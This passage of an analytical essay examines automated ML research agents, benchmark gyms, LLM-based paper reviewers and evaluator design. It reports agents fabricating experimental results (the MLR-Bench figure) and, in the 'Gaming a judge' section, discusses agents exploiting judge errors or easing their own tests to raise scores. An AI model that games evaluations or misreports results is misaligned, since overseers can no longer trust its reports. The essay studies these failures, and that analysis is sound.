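The NanoGPT search illustrates the last row. Claude Code borrowed Contra-Muon from a human contestant, but its step count would have been the same if it had invented the method itself.

Reviewers don't require a state-of-the-art result, either. NeurIPS considers new insight from evaluating existing methods as valuable as a new method. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) includes a review rubric under which lacking a state-of-the-art result is not enough reason to reject a paper. Under the same rubric, an incremental improvement needs a strong case for why it matters.

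Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, goes further and treats the idea as the unit of value in research. He defines an idea as a claim about how or why a system behaves that has stated limits and predicts something researchers can look for. A higher score can support such an idea, but scores can also rise without one.

### Choosing the question

In the tuple $(p, D, c_0, E)$, the designer fixes the problem $p$ before the agent starts. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case that shows how much this matters. A group including Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto studied how to detect when a model loses accuracy unnoticed because new data no longer resemble the data it relies on. Standard statistical tests detect changes in the data, but they also raise an alarm when the change is harmless, which makes them useless in critical settings. The group wanted an alarm that goes off only when accuracy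 has materially dropped. An agent rewarded for detecting every change would have become better at raising the unnecessary alarms the group wanted to avoid.

Setting the direction of research can account for a large share of its value even if it takes up as little of the work as Anthropic estimates, because a badly chosen question wastes all the hours that follow. This holds even if humans supply the question, and one good question can keep a team of agents busy for months.

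Working on a score can also lead researchers to their next question. Faster R-CNN, which won NeurIPS's *Test of Time Award*, is a method for finding the objects in a picture. Earlier systems had cut the running time so much that proposing which regions to examine had become the bottleneck, and the paper introduced a network to do that step faster. An agent could find this kind of question by timing each part of a program. It could not have found the Toronto group's question that way, because the older detectors might have been improving on their own metric all along.

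### Deciding what evidence would settle it

Kirgis and colleagues don't explain why agents can't use hill-climbing to arrive at a set of hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question. The reason is that hill-climbing compares two candidates by the same evaluation $E$, whereas a researcher who designs an experiment is choosing $E$. If an agent is allowed to change $E$ as well as its submission, the quickest way to raise its score is to make the test easier, so it needs some other standard for judging tests.

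One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked on the Toronto group's question and got this part wrong. It tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also built a simpler detector that beat two published methods on synthetic data, but Nguyen still gave the paper 1 out of 6. On real data, the detector's score dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing.

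Statistics offers a partial reply, because one can compute how informative an experiment should be. Let $\theta$ stand for whichever hypothesis is true and $y$ for the result of experiment $x$. The expected information gain is

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(\theta \mid y)\right]$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. With two equally likely hypotheses, the uncertainty is 1 bit. An experiment that would come out the same way under both gains 0 bits, and one whose results always tell them apart gains the full 1.

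An agent could hill-climb on that number, but only after someone has chosen the hypotheses and given each a probability. If the true explanation isn't among them, the formula can give the highest score to an experiment that distinguishes between two wrong ones. The difficulty is then in choosing the hypotheses, which is the first item on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

However, a language model can draw hypotheses from what it learned in training instead of finding them by hill-climbing. Authors from both groups in Kirgis and colleagues' study found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. The argument therefore applies to hill-climbing rather than to agents in general. A gym can use an agent's ability to propose hypotheses, but its score doesn't reward the agent for choosing well among them.

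### Explaining why a method works

Mixup trains a classifier on blends of two examples, $x_\lambda = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$, with their labels blended in the same proportion. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the model might train on a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog, labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. A gym would measure whether this improves accuracy.

The explanation for mixup is that it makes the model's output change in a roughly straight line between examples. Diaz-Rodriguez points out that researchers can check the consequences of this separately from accuracy. The output should change almost linearly as one example is gradually blended into another, and the model should memorise fewer wrong labels when researchers deliberately corrupt some of them. An agent that found mixup by chance would earn the same reward whether or not it had worked out the explanation or its consequences.

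Some influential explanations beat no benchmark at all. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that an extremely wide neural network trains almost like a much simpler model, one that is linear in the weights $w$ around their starting values $w_0$:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

This result, the neural tangent kernel, gave theorists a version of training they could analyse exactly. It also predicts that real networks will follow their linear versions early in training, and that wider networks will follow them more closely. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training both versions and comparing them. The test depended on how closely the two agreed, which a task metric such as accuracy doesn't measure.

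Diaz-Rodriguez argues that lasting progress depends on understanding mechanisms, even in engineering, where a method that works may seem worth having without an explanation. His claim is partly about later results. If he is right, good explanations should eventually raise scores too, but a gym doesn't measure this benefit because the episode ends long before anyone uses the explanations.

He also addresses a more awkward objection, that researchers can unconsciously tune an experiment built around one idea until it confirms the idea, whereas benchmarks are harder to manipulate. He proposes specifying the expected pattern and adding negative controls, which are cases where the idea predicts no effect. But he also accepts coarse patterns such as "usually increasing", with some exceptions, which leaves a hopeful researcher a fair amount of room to find confirmation.

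### Failures worth knowing about

Karl and colleagues give a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues as an example of a famous negative result. The paper analysed why a standard approach failed for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, then after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$ of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from the distant past. Researchers later designed the LSTM, another kind of network, largely to get round this problem, known as vanishing gradients.

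In a gym, an attempt that fails to improve the score earns no extra reward for being informative. The 680 experiments that Karpathy's agent rejected may have helped it decide what to try next, but they don't count toward the result. Karl and colleagues worry about a similar problem in human research, where people waste computing time on ideas that others have already seen fail because the community publishes only successes. They compare such a community to a reinforcement-learning algorithm without negative feedback.

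Most failures are not very interesting, though, and Karpathy's rejected experiments are unlikely to include a finding as important as the vanishing-gradient paper's. NeurIPS has a separate category for negative results, but it requires them to be surprising, to change how researchers approach an important question, and to rest on deeper analysis than a report that an experiment didn't work.

Agents can also keep better records than people do, and later researchers can learn from a published log like Prime Intellect's that a change did not help. Bengio and colleagues worked out the reason for a failure, but an agent rewarded for its final score has little incentive to do that once it can move on to another idea.

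### Making a metric where none existed

ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs from 2009, was not an attempt to beat a score. Three years later, a neural network called AlexNet won a competition based on it by a margin that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. Diaz-Rodriguez lists AlexNet as an example of benchmark-driven work, and it is a very good one, but other people had to build the benchmark first. MLGym is the same kind of contribution as ImageNet, and none of its tasks would reward an agent for inventing MLGym.

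New phenomena raise the same problem. Researchers found that training a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect they call emergent misalignment. They had to notice the effect before anyone could build a score for it. Conferences do recognise work on measurement. NeurIPS (2025) gave one of its four best-paper awards to a paper from its datasets and benchmarks track.

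When an agent designs a benchmark, a gym could perhaps reward part of what makes it good. A script could check whether the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones and gives similar results when repeated. But a benchmark could pass both checks and still measure something nobody cares about. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that every benchmark reflects a view of what is important, and someone still has to decide whether that view is right.

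### Objectives and stepping stones

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that pursuing a score can prevent a search from reaching the goal that the score measures. The paper calls such an objective deceptive. Its everyday example is a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and releases them when you push them together, though that seems like the wrong direction.

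The same thing can happen in a gym. Suppose a baseline scores 70. Change A alone lowers the score to 68, change B alone lowers it to 69, and the two together raise it to 75. An agent that keeps only improvements will reject both changes and never try them together.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what it has already produced. They tested it on a simulated robot in a maze, where heading straight for the exit leads into dead ends, and on a simulated two-legged walker. Novelty search found the way out of the maze in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded progress towards the exit, and its walkers went significantly further.

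These experiments weaken the case for using a score to guide a search, but Lehman and Stanley still used one to judge success, by checking whether the robot had reached the exit. Novelty is also a computed number, and a person must decide which differences in behaviour count towards it. A robot in a maze can end up in only a limited number of places, whereas a research agent could produce new and useless experiments forever. Lehman and Stanley also say that novelty search is no panacea, and they cite researchers who think the importance of deception may be exaggerated.

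Zou and colleagues' comparison suggests that deception is often mild on ordinary tasks. The simple Autoresearch loop nearly matched an elaborate tree search, although it stalled where few small edits helped. Lehman and Stanley expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious, but the tasks in the comparison hardly test that claim because the agent starts with a working program and tries to improve it.

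For ambitious goals, the evidence comes mainly from history. Stanley and Lehman note in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that the Wright brothers needed an engine, and that the first engines weren't invented for aeroplanes. Microwave ovens came from radar, after Percy Spencer noticed in 1946 that a magnetron tube had melted the chocolate in his pocket. According to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Stanley and Lehman think objectives are deceptive for "just about any problem that's interesting".

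A few well-chosen inventions are weak evidence that research goes better without objectives. The Wright brothers were trying to fly, and the engineers who put magnetrons into radar sets were trying to build radar, so these examples support having many different objectives at least as well as they support having none. They also leave out the aimless projects that led nowhere. If the examples do favor having many objectives, they are a stronger objection to a laboratory that relies on one metric than to one that runs hundreds of unrelated tasks and lets agents borrow results between them.

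### Insufficient, or poor evidence?

Karl and colleagues write that "predictive performance alone is not a good indicator" of a publication's worth. This phrase mixes the claim that a gain on a metric is not sufficient for a contribution with the claim that a gain is not good evidence of one. People who establish the first claim often argue as if they had also established the second.

MLGym's CIFAR-10 result is enough to establish the first claim, which needs only one counterexample. The gain in accuracy was large and real, but researchers learned nothing new from it about classifying images.

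The second claim is about how often gains and contributions go together. Write $C$ for "this proposal is a contribution" and $G$ for "this proposal raised the score". Bayes' rule gives the odds of a contribution after a gain:

$$\frac{P(C \mid G)}{P(\text{not } C \mid G)} = \frac{P(G \mid C)}{P(G \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in 20 is a contribution, and that 80% of contributions raise the score but only 20% of other proposals do. If a proposal raises the score, the probability that it is a contribution rises from 5% to about 17% (odds of 1:19 to 4:19). Most proposals that raise the score are still not contributions, so the first claim holds. But reading only those proposals turns up contributions more than three times as often as reading at random, so the second claim is false in this example.

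A higher score is therefore weaker evidence of a research contribution when an unremarkable idea can easily raise it. MLGym's CIFAR-10 baseline is so weak that almost any sensible change beats it, so a gain there is very poor evidence. A new NanoGPT speedrun record is better evidence because many contestants have already tried the obvious changes, but even there agents broke records largely by recombining known methods.

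The evidence from published benchmarks is mixed on whether a better score reflects a valuable advance. Dehghani and colleagues found that the choice of tasks can significantly change which algorithm looks better. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of Kaggle competitions in which several winning margins were smaller than the noise in the evaluation. They also cite a review that found 2,212 studies of machine-learning models for COVID-19, examined the 62 most promising, and judged none of the models clinically useful. AlexNet's score, however, did signal an important advance.

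Peer review is not a very reliable alternative. Kirgis and colleagues report that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. A score may be weak evidence of a contribution, but it may still compare quite well with a single reviewer's judgment.

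Sometimes the gain in the metric is all that matters. A cut in training time like the one Karpathy's agent found saves money even if nobody learns why the changes work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay discussing their study with Kirgis, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that companies have used agents productively to make AI systems more efficient. They expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, but doubt that it will lead to explosive progress in AI as a whole.

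A research group could also use the score as a filter and have people read only the proposals that pass. In the invented example, this would remove about three-quarters of the reading and lose one contribution in five. The losses would probably fall most heavily on new ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), which argues for shared scored tasks in science, concedes that a new concept can hardly compete immediately with one developed over two decades. The 1994 paper on vanishing gradients would also have failed the filter, because it explained a failure and did not set a record score.

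## The case for rewarding more than one number

If a task metric leaves out much of what makes research valuable, a gym's designer can try to measure more of it. Agents would still run experiments, but their reward would also depend on whether the work is new, sound or interesting. This compromise keeps the feedback automatic, as the advocates of scores want. But no script can compute soundness or interest, so the gym needs a judge, which in practice is usually another language model.

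The designer must also decide how to combine the judgements with the metric. Let $G(a)$ be the gain of a submission $a$ on the task metric, and $J_1(a), \dots, J_k(a)$ the judges' ratings, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(a) = w_0\,G(a) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,J_i(a)$$

When scores are added, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. If gain and novelty count equally, a bizarre idea with 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for gain does as well as an idea with 0.5 for both. A geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used to combine benchmarks, gives the two ideas 0.3 and 0.5. A judgement can also serve as a gate that an idea must pass before the agent may test it. Prime Intellect used a novelty check in this way, and it brought no improvement.

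### Where the extra judgements can come from

The most direct option is to have a model review the finished paper using a conference's reviewer instructions. This covers everything a reviewer might care about, but the agent gets only one verdict, at the end of a long project. A rubric splits the verdict into narrower questions, such as whether the paper compares its method with a recent baseline or whether the numbers in its tables match the experiment logs. People can check the answers to narrow questions more easily, but a paper can satisfy every item and still be pointless.

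Novelty can be computed after a fashion. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search rates a candidate $x$ by its average distance $d$ from the $k$ most similar candidates seen so far:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

For a robot in a maze, $d$ is the distance between the places where two runs ended. For research ideas, the easiest choice is the difference between two ideas' descriptions, but an agent can increase $d$ by describing an old idea in new words. A diversity bonus applies the same formula within a batch of proposals. It addresses the narrowing of ideas that Wen and colleagues saw.

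Finally, agents can build the evaluator themselves, or a search can improve the evaluator and the agents together, so that the standard rises as the work gets better.

### From an idea to a reviewed paper

The AI Scientist, a system developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic partners, includes several of these judgements. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first version, and a version with tree search followed in 2025. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both. The system uses its judgements to choose what to work on next but does not train any model on them.

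In the 2024 version, a person supplies a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and one or two example ideas. A language model proposes variations and rates each from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches the scientific literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work. The system runs up to five experiments in sequence and writes them up, at a cost of about $10 to $15 per paper.

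The 2025 version needs only a broad theme and writes its first program itself. Its experiments form a tree, in which each node is a script together with its results. The search goes through four stages:

1. A preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic version of the experiment works.
2. Hyperparameter tuning, which ends when training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets.
3. The main research agenda, which ends when the computing budget for the stage runs out.
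4. Ablations, in which the system removes or changes one component at a time to see how much each contributes. These also continue until the budget runs out.

If a script crashes, or a vision model flags its plots as misleading, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. GPT-4o chooses which working node to extend based on the metrics, the course of training and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising node to start the next one from. An MLGym agent that hill-climbs would keep the node with the best score.

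The system judges experiments less rigorously during the search than this may suggest. The prompt that asks a model to find the biggest problem with an experiment includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor because we'll take care of that later". The system later repeats experiments with different random seeds, but a model may already have discarded other branches based on a single run.

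A language model then drafts the paper, looks up literature to cite and revises the figures with help from the vision model. In the last step, the Automated Reviewer, o4-mini writes five separate reviews under NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as an area chair, reading the reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper.

### How good the automated reviewer is

Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers however many there are of each:

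$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{accepted papers it accepts}}{\text{all accepted papers}} + \frac{\text{rejected papers it rejects}}{\text{all rejected papers}}\right)$$

Guessing gives 50%. The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with one committee's decisions treated as correct and the other's as predictions. The model's training data may include the outcomes of papers from 2017 to 2024, but it does not include those of the 2025 papers.

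| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy supports this, though they note that the two sets of papers differ. However, it accepts half of the bad papers, whereas the human committee made the opposite mistake and rejected half of the good ones.

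This matters a great deal if agents produce papers in bulk. Suppose agents write 100 papers and 10 deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 55 papers, of which 8 are good. The human committee would accept about 20, of which 5 are good. A laboratory that rewarded acceptance by the Automated Reviewer would mostly reward weak papers.

A stricter prompt can fix some of this. When Yamada and colleagues told the reviewer to reject papers if unsure, the share of bad papers it accepted fell from 45% to 18%, but the share of good papers it rejected rose from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy barely changed. The choice of model affects the acceptance threshold just as much. In the same tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers that had been rejected, and GPT-4o rejected 88% of those that had been accepted. The reviewer can rank papers somewhat better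 than chance, but the prompt largely determines how good a paper must be for the reviewer to accept it.

Yamada and colleagues also report that newer models and longer searches produce better papers. Both trends are based on the Automated Reviewer's scores, so its errors affect them too.

### Three submissions to a workshop

In 2025 the team also tested the system with human reviewers, submitting three generated papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results in deep learning with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

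The workshop was fairly easy to get into. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People also picked the three papers' ideas from 161 that the system had generated, and the final manuscripts from 37 drafts. They checked whether the ideas suited the workshop, whether the code did what the idea required and whether the formatting was right, but did not edit the text.

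As Yamada and colleagues point out, the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, at greater cost, but someone would have had to find them among the rest. The Automated Reviewer could not have been relied on for this, since with its standard prompt it rated all three below the acceptance threshold. It picked out the successful paper only after the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop.

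The successful paper supports the case for a wider reward. It tested whether a recurrent network handles new combinations of familiar parts better if training penalises large changes in the network's internal representation from one input to the next. The method did not help, so a gym that rewarded only higher accuracy would have given the agent nothing, but the reviewers valued the clear negative result.

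The reviewers also missed some serious faults. When the team examined the code, it found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The paper was so unclear about where it applied the penalty that one reviewer's summary wrongly says it was applied to the network's hidden state. Human reviewers who see only a manuscript can't be expected to catch the overlap, and neither can the Automated Reviewer, which the team designed to read only the finished paper.

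### Ratings before and after the experiments

Judging an idea before anyone runs it would take much less work than running it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such judgements hold up once the ideas are carried out. An earlier study had collected ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and some from an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and experts had rated the AI ideas higher. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from a topic of their choice, without saying where it came from. The researchers spent 103 hours on average carrying out their ideas, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind.

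| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects, that difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study establishes that the AI ideas' early lead did not predict how the projects would turn out, but the final difference is too uncertain to show that people have better ideas.

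The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see the results, which baselines were missing and what the computing cost. Six AI ideas had proposed studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic evaluations. Excluding those six ideas does not change the conclusion.

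Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between ratings of ideas before and after execution. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so a reward based on early excitement could push agents in the wrong direction. The early raters were human experts, so a better language model would not necessarily solve the problem. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to predict whether an idea will work and using its predictions as a reward. MLRC-Bench, a benchmark built from research competitions, similarly found that a model's ratings of how innovative solutions were did not predict their performance well. These findings support keeping the experiments in the reward, as the middle view proposes, and weaken the case for adding a novelty rating based on the proposal alone.

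Judging the write-up instead creates another problem, because an agent can make up its results. *MLR-Bench* (2025) gives agents 201 research tasks from conference workshops and uses language models to review the work with a rubric. It reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. A judge that reads only the paper may reward made-up results if they are convincing. An evaluation script that runs the submitted artifact avoids this problem. Yamada and colleagues suggest giving their reviewer the experiment logs as well.

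### Evaluators that agents build

People still write the prompts and rubrics in all these systems. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build the evaluator too. Nine agents each had three hours, $100 for their own thinking and $100 for test runs. Each had to write at least 100 questions, with grading code, whose scores would rank language models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks of coding, office work and reasoning. The agents could see scores for six of the benchmarks and try their questions on four models. The final test added the other eight benchmarks and nine more models, all of which had been hidden from the agents.

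One measure of success is the share of model pairs that an evaluator puts in the same order as the established benchmarks. Coin-flipping scores 50%, and the highest possible score is 91% because the benchmarks disagree with one another. The best agents reached about 75%. A simple alternative reached 68%. For this alternative, people chose sixteen public sources and a program drew 120 questions from them at random. When compared on the same models, only four of the eight agents that completed the test beat the simple alternative by this measure.

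Agents also fitted their evaluators too closely to the benchmarks they could see. The agent running Grok 4.7 chose weights that reproduced the visible results for office work, which put almost all the weight on six of its twenty questions. When Zhang and colleagues weighted all twenty equally, the evaluator's scores matched the benchmarks' scores considerably better. The agent running Claude Fable 5.1 built the evaluator that best reproduced the visible benchmarks' scores, but it did not do best on the hidden ones.

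Each agent had only one attempt, so the agents' rankings may be due to luck. The task is also easier than judging research, because the agents could imitate existing benchmarks, but no established benchmark measures whether a finding is interesting. Unlike an agent in a gym, the models being ranked had not been trained to do well on the new evaluators.

### Evaluators that change between rounds

A fixed judge gives agents a fixed set of weaknesses to exploit. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search that replaces the judge from time to time. Agents in the search edit their own code, and one version evolves paper writers and reviewers side by side. Within a round, one reviewer judges every writer, so the scores are comparable, while new reviewers compete to predict real accept and reject decisions on papers by people. At the end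 of the round, the best new reviewer takes over if it beats the current one, and the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer.

The need for this is clear from their comparison system, which also evolves a reviewer but does not use it to guide the writers. That reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct such a bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of papers by the writers that evolved with it, and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

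The correction might lead a reviewer to reject good papers for their style. Iacob and colleagues treat every AI paper in the collection as one to reject, whatever its merits, so a reviewer can improve by learning to recognise machine-written prose.

Four automated reviewers judged the writers' final papers, and their verdicts differed widely. The prompt-based reviewer from The AI Scientist accepted 5% of the best writer's papers, while the lenient reviewer from the comparison system accepted 86%. All four still preferred that writer to one evolved under a fixed reviewer. If we exclude the reviewer used in the best writer's own search, the others accepted 44% of its papers on average, compared with 26% for the other writer, so it had learned more than how to satisfy one reviewer. But all four reviewers are language models and may share the same preferences, and no human read any of the papers.

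### Gaming a judge

An agent rewarded for a judge's approval can exploit the judge's mistakes, just as it can exploit a faulty metric. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, warns that automated reviews can be lenient or open to manipulation. It also describes ARIS, a system that raised a draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight by repeatedly reviewing and revising the draft. ARIS ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so the paper probably improved, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the 2.5-point gain came from better research and how much from better presentation.

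Some gaming happens even if the agent never tries. Write a judge's score as $J = V + e$, where $V$ is the real quality of a paper and $e$ is the judge's error. If a search keeps the papers with the highest scores, it favours large errors as well as high quality. When $V$ and $e$ are independent and follow bell curves, the share of a high score's lead over the average that reflects real quality is

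$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are their variances. If errors vary as much as quality does, half of the apparent lead is error. An agent that actively looks for the judge's weak spots would make this worse.

A language model judge is also harder to audit than a metric. If an agent cheats a script, say by training on the test data, a person can usually find the lines responsible in the submission. But if the agent sways a judge with a flattering phrase, there is nothing wrong in the code to find. The judge's written reasons are of limited help because they are also generated text and may leave out what influenced the decision.

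The usual reply is that several imperfect signals are harder to game together than one. The same model shows when this works. If we average $m$ judges whose errors have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the variance of the error becomes

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Using four judges whose errors are unrelated raises the share of the lead that is real from 50% to 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four judges raise it only to 62%, and no number of judges can raise it above 67%. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews come from the same model with the same prompt, so their errors are probably highly correlated. In Yamada and colleagues' tests, using five reviews instead of one raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 77%, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

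Signals of different kinds should do better, and Iacob and colleagues have some evidence that they do. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, they compared a search that used only the tests with one that also used an evolving code reviewer. Adding the reviewer raised the share of held-out tasks that the resulting agents passed from 75.0% to 82.1%. On a second set of programming tasks, the gain was smaller, from 69.9% to 71.7%. The reviewer made the search more effective, but Iacob and colleagues did not measure whether it made the agents cheat less. Chen and colleagues' success on hidden benchmarks is also encouraging, but they did not run the same search with a single benchmark, so it is unclear how much the combination contributed.

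A direct test would run one search against a single judge and another against several, then have people rate the results without knowing which search produced them. This need not be very expensive, since Si and colleagues paid $50 per review, or about $9,000 for 181 expert reviews.

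## How much freedom the tasks give, and what agents do with it

Nathani and colleagues call MLGym's tasks open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues use that word for the kind of research that tasks with a fixed metric leave out. They mean different kinds of freedom, so it helps to ask what a gym lets the agent choose.

Three more gyms are useful for comparison. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven unsolved problems from competitions at machine-learning conferences. In *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent must invent a better version of one component of a system, such as a loss function or an optimiser. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a base language model and ten hours to make it good at a particular task.

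| | MLGym | FML-bench | MLRC-Bench | MLS-Bench | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed, down to one component | fixed |
| Data | supplied | supplied | supplied | supplied | free, except test data |
| Metric | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Files the agent may edit | all but the data and evaluation script | those on a list | one folder | marked regions of the code | all but the evaluation code |
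| Compute | 30 minutes per training run | one GPU | one GPU, 30 minutes to 3.5 hours per run | capped model size, fixed training set-up | one H100 GPU |
| Length | 50 steps | 100 experiments | 50 steps and 5 hours on most tasks | 20 actions, including 3 tests | 10 hours |

The five gyms let the agent choose the method but not the question or the metric, and only PostTrainBench lets it choose the data. Kirgis and colleagues therefore list both MLS-Bench and PostTrainBench under automatically verifiable tasks, although they consider MLS-Bench the closest in that group to their own open-ended tests.

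A task can let agents choose their method without requiring a new one. Lyu and colleagues compared 20 benchmarks and judged that PostTrainBench, the freest of the five, doesn't require new methods at all, while MLGym partly does.

### A definition that depends on an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness more strictly. A system is open-ended to an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. An observer who has seen everything up to time $t$ tries to predict what the system will produce at a later time $T$, with expected error $\ell(t,T)$.

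- Novel: for any $t$ and $T$, some still later output $T'$ is harder to predict, so $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$.
- Learnable: for any $t$ and $T$, seeing more of the history before $T$ helps, so $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$ for some $t'$ between them.

In a gym, the outputs are the agent's successive programs. If the agent only sweeps the learning rate, an observer can soon guess the next program, so the programs are not novel. If it writes programs at random, they keep surprising the observer, but the earlier ones don't help predict the later ones, so they are not learnable. Open-ended research would have to be both novel and learnable, with each result surprising the observer at first but making sense after they have followed the work.

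Strictly speaking, no gym task can meet this definition, because it describes the system that produces the outputs rather than the problem the system works on. It also requires endless surprises, whereas an MLGym episode ends after 50 steps. A task can at most allow open-ended behaviour. The definition doesn't involve a score either, so an agent can raise accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 without being open-ended if any practitioner would have predicted its programs.

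How open a gym is in practice therefore depends on how agents use their freedom and whether using more of it raises their scores.

### Six strategies on 18 tasks

FML-bench provides the most controlled evidence on what agents do with the freedom they are given. Zou and colleagues built its 18 tasks from public research code in ten areas, including fairness, privacy, causality and unlearning (making a model forget particular data). Each task starts from an established method that the agent must improve. Six agents that differed only in how they chose the next experiment each worked on every task three times, for 324 runs.

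Zou and colleagues put the test results on a common scale:

$$I = \frac{x - b}{R}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's test result, $b$ is the baseline's, and $R$ is the distance between the best and worst values the metric can take. When lower values are better, the numerator is $b - x$. A result worse than the baseline counts as zero. In one task, 20 clients with different mixes of photographs train a classifier together. The baseline's accuracy is 0.453, and Autoresearch reached 0.730 on average. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so $R = 1$ and the improvement is (0.730 − 0.453)/1 = 0.277.

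Averaged over all 18 tasks, the hill-climber Autoresearch (0.192) nearly ties with the best tree search, the second version of The AI Scientist (0.193). Three of the tasks have no natural worst value and use the baseline instead, which makes their numbers much larger. The unlearning task alone accounts for about a quarter of each agent's total. Without those three tasks, the averages are 0.162 for Autoresearch and 0.161 for the tree search, so the scaling doesn't explain the near-tie.

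### Dense and sparse opportunities

Despite the tie, results differ greatly between tasks. Autoresearch does well on tasks where small edits often help and stalls where they rarely do. Zou and colleagues suggest that tree search or evolutionary search works better on the latter because it keeps weaker programs and may find a way past the plateau.

To test this, they measured how much improvement the agents found per unit of change to the code. They used GraphCodeBERT, a model that turns a program into a list of numbers so that programs with similar structure get similar lists. Let $d_k$ be the distance of the program at step $k$ from the baseline, $d_{\max}$ the largest distance in the run, and $\text{imp}_k$ the improvement at that step. The opportunity density is

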